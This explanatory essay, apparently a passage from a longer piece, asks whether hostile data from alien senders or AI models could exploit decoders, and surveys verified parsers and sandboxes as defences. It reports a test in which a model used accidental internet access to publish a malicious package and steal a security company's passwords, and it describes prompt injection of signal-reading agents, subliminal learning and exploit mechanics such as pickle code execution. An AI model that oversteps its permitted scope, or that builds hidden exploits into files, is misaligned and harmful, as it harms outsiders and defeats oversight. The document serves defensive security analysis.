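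This is speculation, but a published alien message could end up in training data, possibly in hundreds of copies. A model might learn to continue one passage of the message with another. Teaching it to leak passwords or sabotage software would be much harder, because the message would have to contain examples of that behaviour that work on Earth.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect of training data, called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their method. Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data never mentioned the animal, yet the student sometimes picked up the preference. In one of the original experiments, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in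 more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If two models start with the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever that output is about. The numbers contain faint traces of the teacher's weights, and these traces have the same effect only in a model with matching weights. The 2026 paper instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

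An attacker using subliminal learning would therefore generally need the student's base model or a close relative. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, compared with 40 bits for the five unknown instruction codes. People on Earth can download such models for free, but a distant sender could never guess one.

### When an AI agent reads the message

Croft reports that the Breakthrough Listen team, which searches for alien signals, has begun testing language models that look at a plot of a signal, classify it and explain their decision. Researchers at the Allen Telescope Array are working on prototypes of an "agentic observatory", where a model turns a scientist's request into a series of observations and analyses.

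A sender could draw letters in such a plot by slowly switching many tones on and off. Whether a written instruction would change the model's verdict is speculative, since the tests Croft describes use simulated signals without text. The words would have to be in a language the model can read, so a human prankster with a transmitter would be a more likely author than an alien.

Guessing a human language is even less likely to succeed than guessing an instruction set. Suppose a sender knew the 26 letters of the English alphabet and wanted to guess a request 100 characters long, including spaces. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so specifying one takes about 475 bits. Even if a billion billion of them would work, the sender would still be missing more than 400 bits, compared with 124 for the sender without a catalogue who had to guess the details of a conventional exploit.

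But human languages are much easier to learn by observation. A system call number appears only inside programs, while films and news broadcasts are full of people talking about what is on the screen. Languages also change more slowly than computers. A language model would still interpret a message in the English of 1976 correctly, whereas machine code written for a computer of that year would be useless on a modern laptop.

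The firewall reply is weaker when the decoder is a language model, because an attack written in one language may work on many different models. The sender would still have to read Earth's broadcasts, which is extremely difficult from another star. A signal from space in fluent English would also make astronomers suspect a hoax.

A sender who knew no human language might include lessons in its own language, as in Turchin's scheme of pictures and circuit diagrams. We can only speculate about whether a model that had worked out such a language would follow instructions written in it, and the rest of this scenario is also speculative. Most known injections would be of little use to this sender. EchoLeak, for instance, needed a server to receive the stolen data, and an alien sender would have no web address on Earth. The sender also would not know the names of the agent's tools.

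However, any civilization with computers could probably express the instruction "run this program". Ken and Keli Chaffin had to write a simulator to decode the test message from Mars orbit. An agent with access to a command line could write one itself, run the sender's programs on it and continue to the next part of the message. If its operators let it work unattended, no person would decide whether to execute the alien code.

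An agent without tools could still mislead its users by producing a fluent but wrong translation, or by repeating a sender's false promise as if it were a finding. Garrett's concern that people might act on a bad decoding applies even if the sender meant no harm.

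## Data produced by an AI that knows its users' software

The alien sender's main handicap was that it had to guess our instruction codes and system calls, and could not find out which guesses had crashed the decoder. A language model, by contrast, has learned from processor manuals, the source code of widely used decoders and published accounts of exploits. People open documents, pictures and programs from such models every day. A model much better than its users at finding software flaws might be able to make a file that was dangerous to open, and those users would have little chance of noticing the danger.

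### Two senders compared

| | Civilization around another star | AI model on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | almost none, and years out of date | source code and manuals up to its last training, plus anything it can look up |
| Feedback | at least 8.4 years per round trip | within seconds, if it can run a copy of the target |
| Attempts | perhaps ten before astronomers step in | thousands on a copy, then one for each person who opens a file |
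| Bandwidth | about 100 kilobits per second on Carrigan's link | as much as users will download |
| Known motive | none | none established for the model itself, but people can instruct it to attack |

Even a sender with a complete catalogue of Earth's computers and programs would lack about 27 bits of information about the target. An AI agent working on the user's own computer can find 19 of them by running a few commands to look up the processor, the operating system and the version of each library. The remaining 8 bits are for the memory address, which leaves 256 possibilities. Leech's odds depend on random guessing, so they don't apply to such an agent.

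However, an agent like this often doesn't need an exploit, because it can already run commands with whatever permissions the user has given it. A flaw in a decoder would help it only to exceed those permissions, for example by escaping its sandbox or taking over the computer of a colleague who receives the file.

A model that only answers questions in a chat window is worse off than the table suggests. It may know a decoder's source code well, but it usually can't run the decoder, watch it crash and correct the file. It may also not know which version the user has. It would have to write a working exploit on the first attempt, which even Project Zero's specialists didn't manage with the Pixel 9.

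### What AI systems have found in decoders

Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found its first real security flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that a later batch included flaws in ImageMagick, which converts pictures, and FFmpeg, which decodes video and audio for much of the internet. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, and 18 others that were already there, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

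*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a much stronger model. The researchers put a program and its source code into an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and added debugging code if it needed to see more. It therefore had knowledge of its target and feedback from it, both of which Leech's sender lacked. To save effort, the researchers first had a model rate each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Their example of a 5 was code that parses raw data from the internet.

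One result was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides a frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Before the decoder smooths the edge between two blocks, it checks whether they belong to the same slice, using a table that stores a slice number for every position. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can't exceed 65,535, the value the decoder uses to mark positions not assigned to any slice. But the decoder's slice counter has 32 bits and no enforced limit.

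Ordinary videos have a few slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder, which counts from zero, numbers the last one 65,535. It then wrongly treats an unclaimed position next to the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its buffer.

The marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code made it dangerous. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of the testing is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, but a random file is very unlikely to have 65,536 slices in one frame. Several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also revealed faults in the H.265 and AV1 decoders. The H.264 flaw did not lead to a working exploit. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues expected that it would be difficult to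 use for more than a crash.

In June 2026, The Next Web reported that an AI agent from the company Depthfirst had found 21 more previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of C, with an input to demonstrate each. One flaw had been there since 2003. Most were buffer overflows in parsers and in demuxers, which separate a file's sound from its pictures.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running list of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by 2 November and confirmed 94 per cent. Many resemble the overflow in the caption example.

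| File | Software | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| PDF document | LibreOffice | trusts a length field and overflows a buffer |
| Subtitles | libass | reads past the end of a buffer while breaking lines |
| Photo metadata | libvips | goes beyond the end of an array, then writes to a wrong address |
| 7z archive | ClamAV | miscalculates a count through an integer overflow, then overflows a buffer |

Someone who used the virus scanner ClamAV to check a suspicious archive before opening it would already be decoding the archive with faulty software.

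### From a flaw to a working exploit

Until early 2026, models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment.

Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old overflow in the file-sharing server of the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit for it, with no human help after the initial request. FreeBSD does not randomize the address of its core code, so the model could work out the addresses it needed. The exploit also needed a value that depends on the server's identity and start time and has 2³² possibilities. The model found that a server running a newer version of the protocol discloses its identity and approximate start time to unauthenticated clients, so one request reduced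 the search to a few guesses.

The same model found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them over a network. Six months later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five chains of exploits from an unreleased model. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), one gives an attacker full control of a Linux server over the network, with no login and no action by any user, if the server accepts connections through a feature called multipath TCP. Another took over a Mac within seconds of Chrome loading a web page.

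In July 2026, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob attacked OpenAI's public forum with an AI's help, as they describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They noticed that the forum's software passed uploaded HEIC photos, the format iPhones use, to an image decoder called libheif. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to inspect the decoder. Claude found that the installed version lacked fixes that libheif's developers had already made, so a crafted photo could overflow a buffer.

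Two days after starting, rootxharsh and colleagues were running their own code on the forum's server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let them get from the server into employees' ChatGPT accounts and the company's internal code. They reported the flaws the same day. In this case, people chose the target and directed the work, and the model supplied knowledge of the decoder.

The price of an exploit has fallen too. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. These exploits target known flaws and work only for someone who already has access to the computer, so they are not comparable in difficulty to a zero-click attack. Still, Google's experts needed eight person-weeks to exploit the Pixel 9's audio decoder.

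Attackers also have help from AI agents. In November, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) described suspected China-linked hackers whose agents found and exploited an unknown flaw to take over a university's server. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both government-backed groups and criminals are adopting systems of several cooperating agents. A person can therefore have an AI write a malicious file even if the AI itself isn't malicious.

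### How AI output reaches a parser

A model's control over a file's bytes depends on how it makes the file. An image generator typically produces a grid of colour values, which ordinary software then saves as a PNG or JPEG. The generator has about as little influence over the file's length fields as a distant transmitter does over the headers in Breakthrough Listen's files. An agent that writes a script to assemble a PDF byte by byte sets the value of every length field itself, as the makers of FORCEDENTRY did.

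Even plain text can be risky, because chat programs process it before they display it. Rapid7 describes a flaw that made OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac load pictures from addresses in the model's replies without a click. An attacker could have used prompt injection to make the model put secrets into such an address, much as in EchoLeak, though nobody is known to have done so. A hostile model could have done the same without injection. The fetched picture also has to go through an image decoder, so a text-only reply could give the decoder a file in which someone had chosen every byte.

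Program code doesn't need a decoder flaw to execute, because people intend to run it. But it may run sooner than they intend. Installing a Python package, for instance, can execute code from the package before anyone has used it, and many companies automatically install and test whatever a developer or an agent submits.

### Why loading a model can run a program

AI systems increasingly help build other AI systems, so the files they produce can include weight files, which store the numbers a model learned in training. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, traditionally saved weights with *pickle*, a general format for storing Python data.

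A pickle file is a list of commands for rebuilding the data. Most do things like "take the number 3" or "put the last five items into a list". But Python programmers define their own types of object, which pickle's designers could not list in advance, so the format has a command that looks up any installed function by name and another that calls it. An attacker can name the function that passes text to the shell and supply a shell command, which the computer runs while loading the file. This attack corrupts no memory and works with any processor. Python's documentation warns people never to load pickle data they don't trust.

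PyTorch later added a restricted mode that accepts only approved functions and made it the default in January 2025. A few months afterwards, its developers disclosed that in earlier versions a crafted file could run code even in restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434).

A weight file doesn't need commands, since it contains only named arrays of numbers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, introduced the *safetensors* format on that principle in 2022. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The loader rejects headers above 100 megabytes and checks that the arrays fill the rest of the file without gaps or overlaps. The security company Trail of Bits examined the software in 2023 and found no way to run code through it. It did find that some files could be valid in both safetensors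 and another format, which the developers then prevented.

Leaving out commands does not remove ordinary parser bugs. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on home computers, uses the GGUF format, which also begins with a header. In 2024, researchers at the software company Databricks found that the loader decided how much memory to reserve by reading the number of header entries from the file and multiplying it by the size of one entry. A huge number caused an integer overflow, as in FORCEDENTRY, so the loader reserved a buffer that was far too small and wrote entries past its end.

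GGUF files use plain data in place of pickle, but they can also include a template for laying out conversations, written in a small programming language. A popular Python package for llama.cpp ran these templates without a sandbox until May 2024, so a model file could execute commands through its template (CVE-2024-34359).

Training changes only the numbers in a weight file. The software that saves the file writes the header, including its length fields. A model that somehow influenced its own training would still have no control over those fields, but an agent that converts or repackages model files would control them.

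### Whether a model would do it

A model's ability to write an exploit is weak evidence that it would hide one in a file a user requested, such as a birthday card. There appears to be no public case of a model doing this unasked. The closest known incident came in a test where Anthropic had told a model to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The model found a document with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name in the public registry, where anyone could download it for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security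 company that scans new packages, and the package's hidden code sent that company's passwords to the model, which used them to get in.

At first, Anthropic treated this mainly as an operational failure because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also reran the model from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed a related incident that July, in which models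 taking a test exploited unknown flaws to break into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

These incidents are evidence that some models will harm outsiders when doing so helps them finish a task. They are much weaker evidence that models will cause harm when handling ordinary requests. For example, a birthday card is easier to make without an exploit, so a model that pursues only its task has no reason to add one.

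Nobody has reported such a case, but how reassuring that is depends on how well tests detect exploits and which situations they cover. Suppose someone examined a million files from a model with a test that never missed an exploit, and found none. If exploits occurred independently at a fixed rate, that rate would very probably be below 3 in a million, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing one. If the test caught only one exploit in a hundred, the limit would rise to 300 in a million. Exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about are hard to detect, so real tests may be closer to the second kind. The calculation also fails if the model, like one with a backdoor, misbehaves only in rare situations that the sample doesn't include.

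After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, but an exploit inside a picture would not necessarily leave any. The record is also short, because Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, almost never succeeded in developing an exploit on its own. The absence of exploits in earlier models' output may only mean that those models couldn't produce them.

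Crashes are better evidence. If a model sent a million people an exploit that worked one time in 256, it would succeed unnoticed for about 3,900 of them and crash the decoder for the other 996,000. Software companies collect crash reports, and engineers would soon trace that many to one source. So it is unlikely that a model is sending unreliable exploits to many people at present. But a single file, tested beforehand and meant for one person, could escape notice.

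### Whether repairs can keep ahead

The same models can also fix the flaws they find in decoders. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzing, which people also feared would mostly help attackers. Developers can scan their code before release, and no attacker can use a flaw they have removed. Different searchers also tend to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. Google says that Big Sleep, following a lead from Google's threat analysts, found a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about.

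Writing the repair is often the quickest part of fixing a flaw. In DARPA's final, the systems repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws, submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. According to CyberScoop, they also repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java but none of the six in C, the language of most older decoders. Google has since introduced an agent specifically for repairs. Popa and Flynn (2025) justify it in *Introducing CodeMender* by arguing that people alone will struggle to keep up with the number of flaws AI finds.

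The backlog has grown so far. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later figures come from Anthropic's own page.

| Flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

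The repaired share doubled to 12 per cent, while the number still open roughly tripled. Some of the reports were only days old in November, and Anthropic may not hear about every repair, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers. But the reports cover only a small part of the nearly 38,000 candidates the models had produced. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of those candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review, so some may be false alarms.

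One flaw in an FFmpeg audio decoder took longer to report than to fix. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), the company logged the flaw on 26 March, and its partner reported it to FFmpeg on 28 May, 63 days later. FFmpeg released a fix 12 days after that, adding six lines of code that reject a file if it declares too many pieces of sound.

Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some resent the extra work. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes their complaint about a report of a flaw that Big Sleep found in the decoder for a 1995 video game, which came without a fix. They have a point about who should do the work, but an obscure format can be dangerous if software chooses its decoder automatically, as happened with JBIG2 on the iPhone.

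A repair then has to reach users, and in the meantime attackers can study the changed lines to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, where people had needed weeks. Pixel owners waited 82 days for the Dolby repair after the flaw became public. libheif's developers had corrected their code the year before the attack on OpenAI's forum, but they hadn't described the change as a security fix, and it never reached the version the forum used.

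When a file comes from a system more capable than its users, defenders have to find the same flaws as that system and repair them quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs that were already undergoing continuous fuzzing. Mythos Preview gained full control of a program's execution on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never did. A defender who had scanned those ten programs with Opus 4.6 and repaired everything it found could still have been vulnerable to a file from Mythos Preview.

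## How to build a decoder that hostile data cannot exploit

Repairing decoders one flaw at a time may not be enough against a very capable sender. The alternative is a decoder so simple, or so thoroughly checked, that no input can make it misbehave. For the simplest formats, such a decoder needs only a few lines of code.

### A decoder with nothing to exploit

In April 2016, René Heller posted 1,902,341 zeros and ones on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend message from a star 50 light years away. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) reports 66 correct solutions in just over five weeks. The number of bits is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 dots high. The first page shows a frame that marks the page size. The next two list the numbers from 0 to 756 and the first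 757 primes, and the last four contain pictures, including one of an alien.

Once a programmer has worked out the page size, they can fix the decoder's loops and memory before it reads the first bit. The decoder reserves 1,902,341 places for dots and then does this:

```
for page = 0 to 6
  for row = 0 to 756
    for column = 0 to 358
      position = page × 271,763 + row × 359 + column
      dot[position] = black if bit[position] is 1, otherwise white
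```

The message determines only the colour of each dot. It has no effect on how often the loops run or where the decoder writes, so the decoder visits the same places in the same order for every message. If one run stays inside its memory, every run does. The highest position is 6 × 271,763 + 756 × 359 + 358 = 1,902,340, which is the last reserved place because the count starts at 0. In Dullien's terms, no input can put this decoder into a weird state.

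The program should first count the bits in the recording and stop if any are missing. The saved picture also needs care, because many computers automatically examine new files to make previews or search indexes. As FORCEDENTRY showed, such software may infer a file's format from its contents rather than its name. A decoder can keep the sender from exploiting this by starting the file with its own short header and storing each dot as a whole byte, 0 for black and 255 for white. A sender who can choose only between those two bytes can't spell out the characters that mark a PDF or a ZIP archive.

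Heller's picture pages begin with two lines of binary numbers that give a length and a time. The lines above the alien give its height as 2.45 metres and its lifespan as 180 years. The decoder draws these lines as ordinary dots, and a person reads the numbers. A message can therefore contain numbers without any software depending on them.

### Adding a length field

Suppose instead that the pages have different sizes, and each one starts with two 16-bit numbers for its width and height. The sender now influences how often the loops run and where the decoder writes. One successful run no longer proves anything about other messages, so the programmer has to establish five facts for every possible width and height:

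- At least 32 bits of the message remain when the decoder reads the two numbers.
- Width × height does not wrap around to a small number. The largest possible product is 65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225, which just fits into 32 bits.
- The rest of the message contains at least that many bits.
- The memory for the page has room for that many dots.
- The decoder always moves forward. Even a page of size zero uses up its 32-bit header, so a message as long as Heller's can contain at most 59,448 pages.

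Programmers cannot test every case, because one page has 4.3 billion combinations of width and height, and seven pages have 2²²⁴. They instead prove an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after each step. Here, the invariant is that the reading position never lies beyond the end of the message. It is true before the first page, and a page that passes the checks cannot make it false, so it holds however many pages the sender includes.

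### Adding compression

A compressed message might also contain back-references, which copy earlier dots. If the decoder has produced ten dots and a back-reference goes back twelve, the decoder will copy two items from the memory before the picture unless it checks the distance. The programmer must show that the decoder rejects any distance that is zero or exceeds the number of dots produced so far.

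The copied dots also have to fit into the remaining space. The length of the message no longer tightly limits the size of the picture, so the receiver has to set a maximum, for example two million dots, and the decoder must stop there.

Overlapping copies are harder to handle. A command to go back 1 dot and copy 100 is a valid way to repeat the last dot 100 times, even though 99 of those dots do not exist when the command starts. A simple loop that copies one dot at a time handles this correctly. A faster routine that copies eight at a time needs its own proof of correctness, including proof that the last group of eight does not run past the end of the buffer.

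DEFLATE and WebP also let the sender define the code in which the commands are written. The decoder builds lookup tables for that code, and the programmer has to prove that the tables fit in the memory allocated for them, whatever code the sender defines. BLASTPASS exploited a WebP flaw that let these tables overflow that memory.

All these proofs concern safety, so they would also hold for a decoder that ignored the message and drew a blank page. Proving that a decoder draws the right picture requires a precise definition of what every command means.

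### Bounds checks

Most decoders in use are much larger than this one, and many are old C or C++ code. A compiler can help protect them by adding checks that stop the program before it accesses memory outside a buffer.

An option of this kind, called -fbounds-safety, kept Google Project Zero from exploiting the Dolby flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. A malicious file can still stop the decoder, which is a nuisance but gives the attacker no control.

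Newer iPhones also have hardware memory protection meant to catch a program that uses an address for the wrong piece of memory. Google Project Zero concluded that, without the compiler's check, the hardware would not have stopped the Dolby exploit, because the decoder uses its own allocator. Pixel phones have had similar hardware since the Pixel 8, but Google leaves it off unless the owner turns on Advanced Protection mode.

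A bounds check works only if the recorded buffer size is correct. The JBIG2 decoder in FORCEDENTRY checked whether drawing commands stayed on the page, but the attackers had already overwritten the page's recorded height.

### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust apply these checks by default. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Google has been adding Rust to Android for several years, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

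Google's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. The roughly 5 million lines of Rust in Android had produced one, or 0.2 per million. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even with four more flaws, the Rust rate would be a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. Vander Stoep also found that Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in code review, and that engineers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

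The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. It was in a block marked "unsafe", where Rust allows certain risky operations. Such blocks make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code. Android's allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with inaccessible pages, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of silently overwriting other data. Google fixed the flaw before release.

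Older decoders remain in use. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes a flaw in Android's MPEG-2 video decoder, one of 85 flaws that Google listed as fixed on 1 December 2026. The decoder could write outside its memory, which could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. Google had no reports that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent logic errors. ExifTool is written in Perl, which manages memory for the programmer, yet it ran shell commands from a photo's date field.

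### Parsers that come with a proof

Google engineers designed the language Wuffs for decoding untrusted files. Its compiler accepts a program only if it can prove that every buffer access is within bounds and that no calculation overflows. For example, an 8-bit number is always a safe index into a table of 256 entries because it can't exceed 255. If a number could be larger, the programmer has to add a check that it is below 256. Code written in Wuffs cannot open files, use the network or reserve memory. Google's Chrome browser includes the Wuffs GIF decoder. The compiler doesn't check that the output is correct, so a Wuffs decoder can still draw the wrong picture.

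Microsoft's EverParse goes further by generating the parser. According to Ramananandro's *EverParse*, a programmer describes the format in a small language called 3D. For the pages above, the description would state that a 16-bit width and a 16-bit height come first, followed by width × height dots. EverParse translates the description into F*, a language for programs with proofs, and an automatic solver tries to prove the required facts. EverParse produces a parser in C if the solver succeeds; otherwise, the programmer has to correct the description.

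*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) states the guarantee that, for any input, the parser reads only within the buffer it received, its arithmetic never overflows, and it accepts the input if and only if the input fits the description.

EverParse also prevents an attack that ordinary bounds checks miss. Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer, reads messages from memory that a hostile virtual machine can change at any time. The attacker could declare a length of 10, wait for Hyper-V to check it, and then change it to 50. EverParse's code reads each byte at most once, so it uses the same length it checked.

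Microsoft has used EverParse in Windows and its Azure cloud since 2019, and every network packet that passes through Hyper-V goes through a parser that EverParse generated. The format descriptions for Hyper-V total 6,000 lines. EverParse took 82 seconds to check the proofs and generate 30,000 lines of C from these descriptions. The generated code slowed the system by less than 2 per cent.

The formats that Ramananandro lists are mostly for network messages and certificates. Photo and video decoders have to decompress and transform the data as well as check its fields. The proof also covers only the parser, not the code that uses its results. If the format description allows a dangerous value, a correct parser will accept it.

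### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

Before 2026, proofs about software were expensive because experts wrote most of them by hand. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove part of a compiler correct. The 7,800-line proof took about 96 hours, whereas a comparable one had taken several months by hand, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

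Similar results came from F*, the language EverParse is built on. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of F* in a few weeks, covering around 50 textbook data structures and algorithms. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents have since written a verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS implementation has to parse messages from strangers, so it is closer to a decoder than the textbook algorithms are.

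Writing a proof therefore takes much less work than it did, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) found in *Proofs Promptly* that the expert only had to describe the problem, review the AI's specifications, and occasionally supply an invariant. An earlier Microsoft project, 3DGen, had AI agents draft 3D descriptions for 20 network protocols and compared the resulting parsers with existing ones, but people still had to review the descriptions.

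The program lean-zip shows why that review matters. It compresses and decompresses data in the DEFLATE format, and AI agents wrote it and partly proved it correct in the language Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) presents its main theorem, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful for backups, but it covers only streams that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would write a stream that no compressor would produce.

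*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on lean-zip. The agent ran the program nearly 106 million times on malformed input in about 19 hours and found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It found two faults in code that the proofs did not cover, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either.

The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's list of files, which nobody had proved anything about. It read a length from the archive and requested that much memory without comparing the length with the archive's size, the third check in the list for the page format. An archive with a stated length of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

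The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records to each memory request. If the archive declares a length of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program reads the file into them. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

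### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage if all of this fails. Chrome's developers follow a "Rule of 2", which allows code to have at most two of three properties: handling untrusted input, being written in an unsafe language, and running without a sandbox. They have replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with versions written in Rust.

Apple introduced the BlastDoor sandbox in 2020. Most of the code inside it is written in Swift, a memory-safe language, and that code has no network access and almost no file access. FORCEDENTRY's decoder ran outside BlastDoor, in a process called IMTranscoderAgent. That process was also sandboxed, and Beer and Groß describe how the attackers escaped it.

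Apple's programs can filter a list with a short written condition, such as "names that begin with t". Since 2007, these conditions have also been able to call other functions, so a condition can be a small script. The attackers used the computer they built from drawing commands only to start such a script.

The script sent a package of data to CommCenter, the process that manages the phone's mobile connection. The sandbox allowed this, and the channel accepted almost any type of object. The package contained another script, again written as a condition. As a precaution, Apple keeps a condition that arrives in a package disabled until some code approves it. But one Apple library, meant for prototyping, approved and ran any condition it unpacked. CommCenter had not loaded that library, so the attackers put a speech-synthesis voice at the front of the package, because unpacking the voice made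 CommCenter load the library.

The second script, now running outside the sandbox, sent the phone's model and iOS version to the attackers' server, then downloaded and ran the next stage of the attack. The escape did not depend on a particular version of iOS. It also corrupted no memory, so neither bounds checks nor memory tagging could have stopped it. In iOS 15.1, Apple restricted what conditions can do. Beer and Groß warned that an attacker inside that sandbox could probably still reach nearly all of the phone's code for unpacking objects.

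The exploit therefore escaped the sandbox through another parser that accepted untrusted data. A photo or messaging app needs many such connections to the rest of the phone, but a decoder for a SETI message needs only one file to read and one to write.

Even an imperfect sandbox makes attacks take more work. Android normally restricts which system calls a media decoder can make, but the Pixel 9 lacked this restriction. Google Project Zero estimated that the restriction would have added at least a month to the work on the Dolby exploit.

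### What a proof leaves out

A proof usually concerns a program's source code, which a compiler then translates into machine instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, the decoder may not do what the programmer proved. Researchers have proved much of the C compiler CompCert correct. A 2011 test of C compilers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization steps, but found some in the unverified part that first reads the source code.

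The software that checks proofs can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that let a short, bogus proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have fixed it. A second checker, written independently, would probably reject such a proof, because it is unlikely to have the same bug.

Hardware faults can break a correct decoder, as Dullien's flipped bit did. In the decoder for Heller's message, nearly all the memory holds dots, so a random flip would most likely spoil one dot, though a flip in a loop counter could do more harm. Attackers on Earth can cause flips deliberately with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses the same rows of a memory chip hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second. No change to Heller's message could make the decoder do this, because it accesses its memory in the same order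 whatever the message's bits are.

A proof about a decoder does not cover what people do with the picture. If one of the seven pages had shown the circuit diagram of Turchin's simple computer, the decoder would have drawn the diagram correctly, and somebody could have built the computer.

### What this means for a received signal

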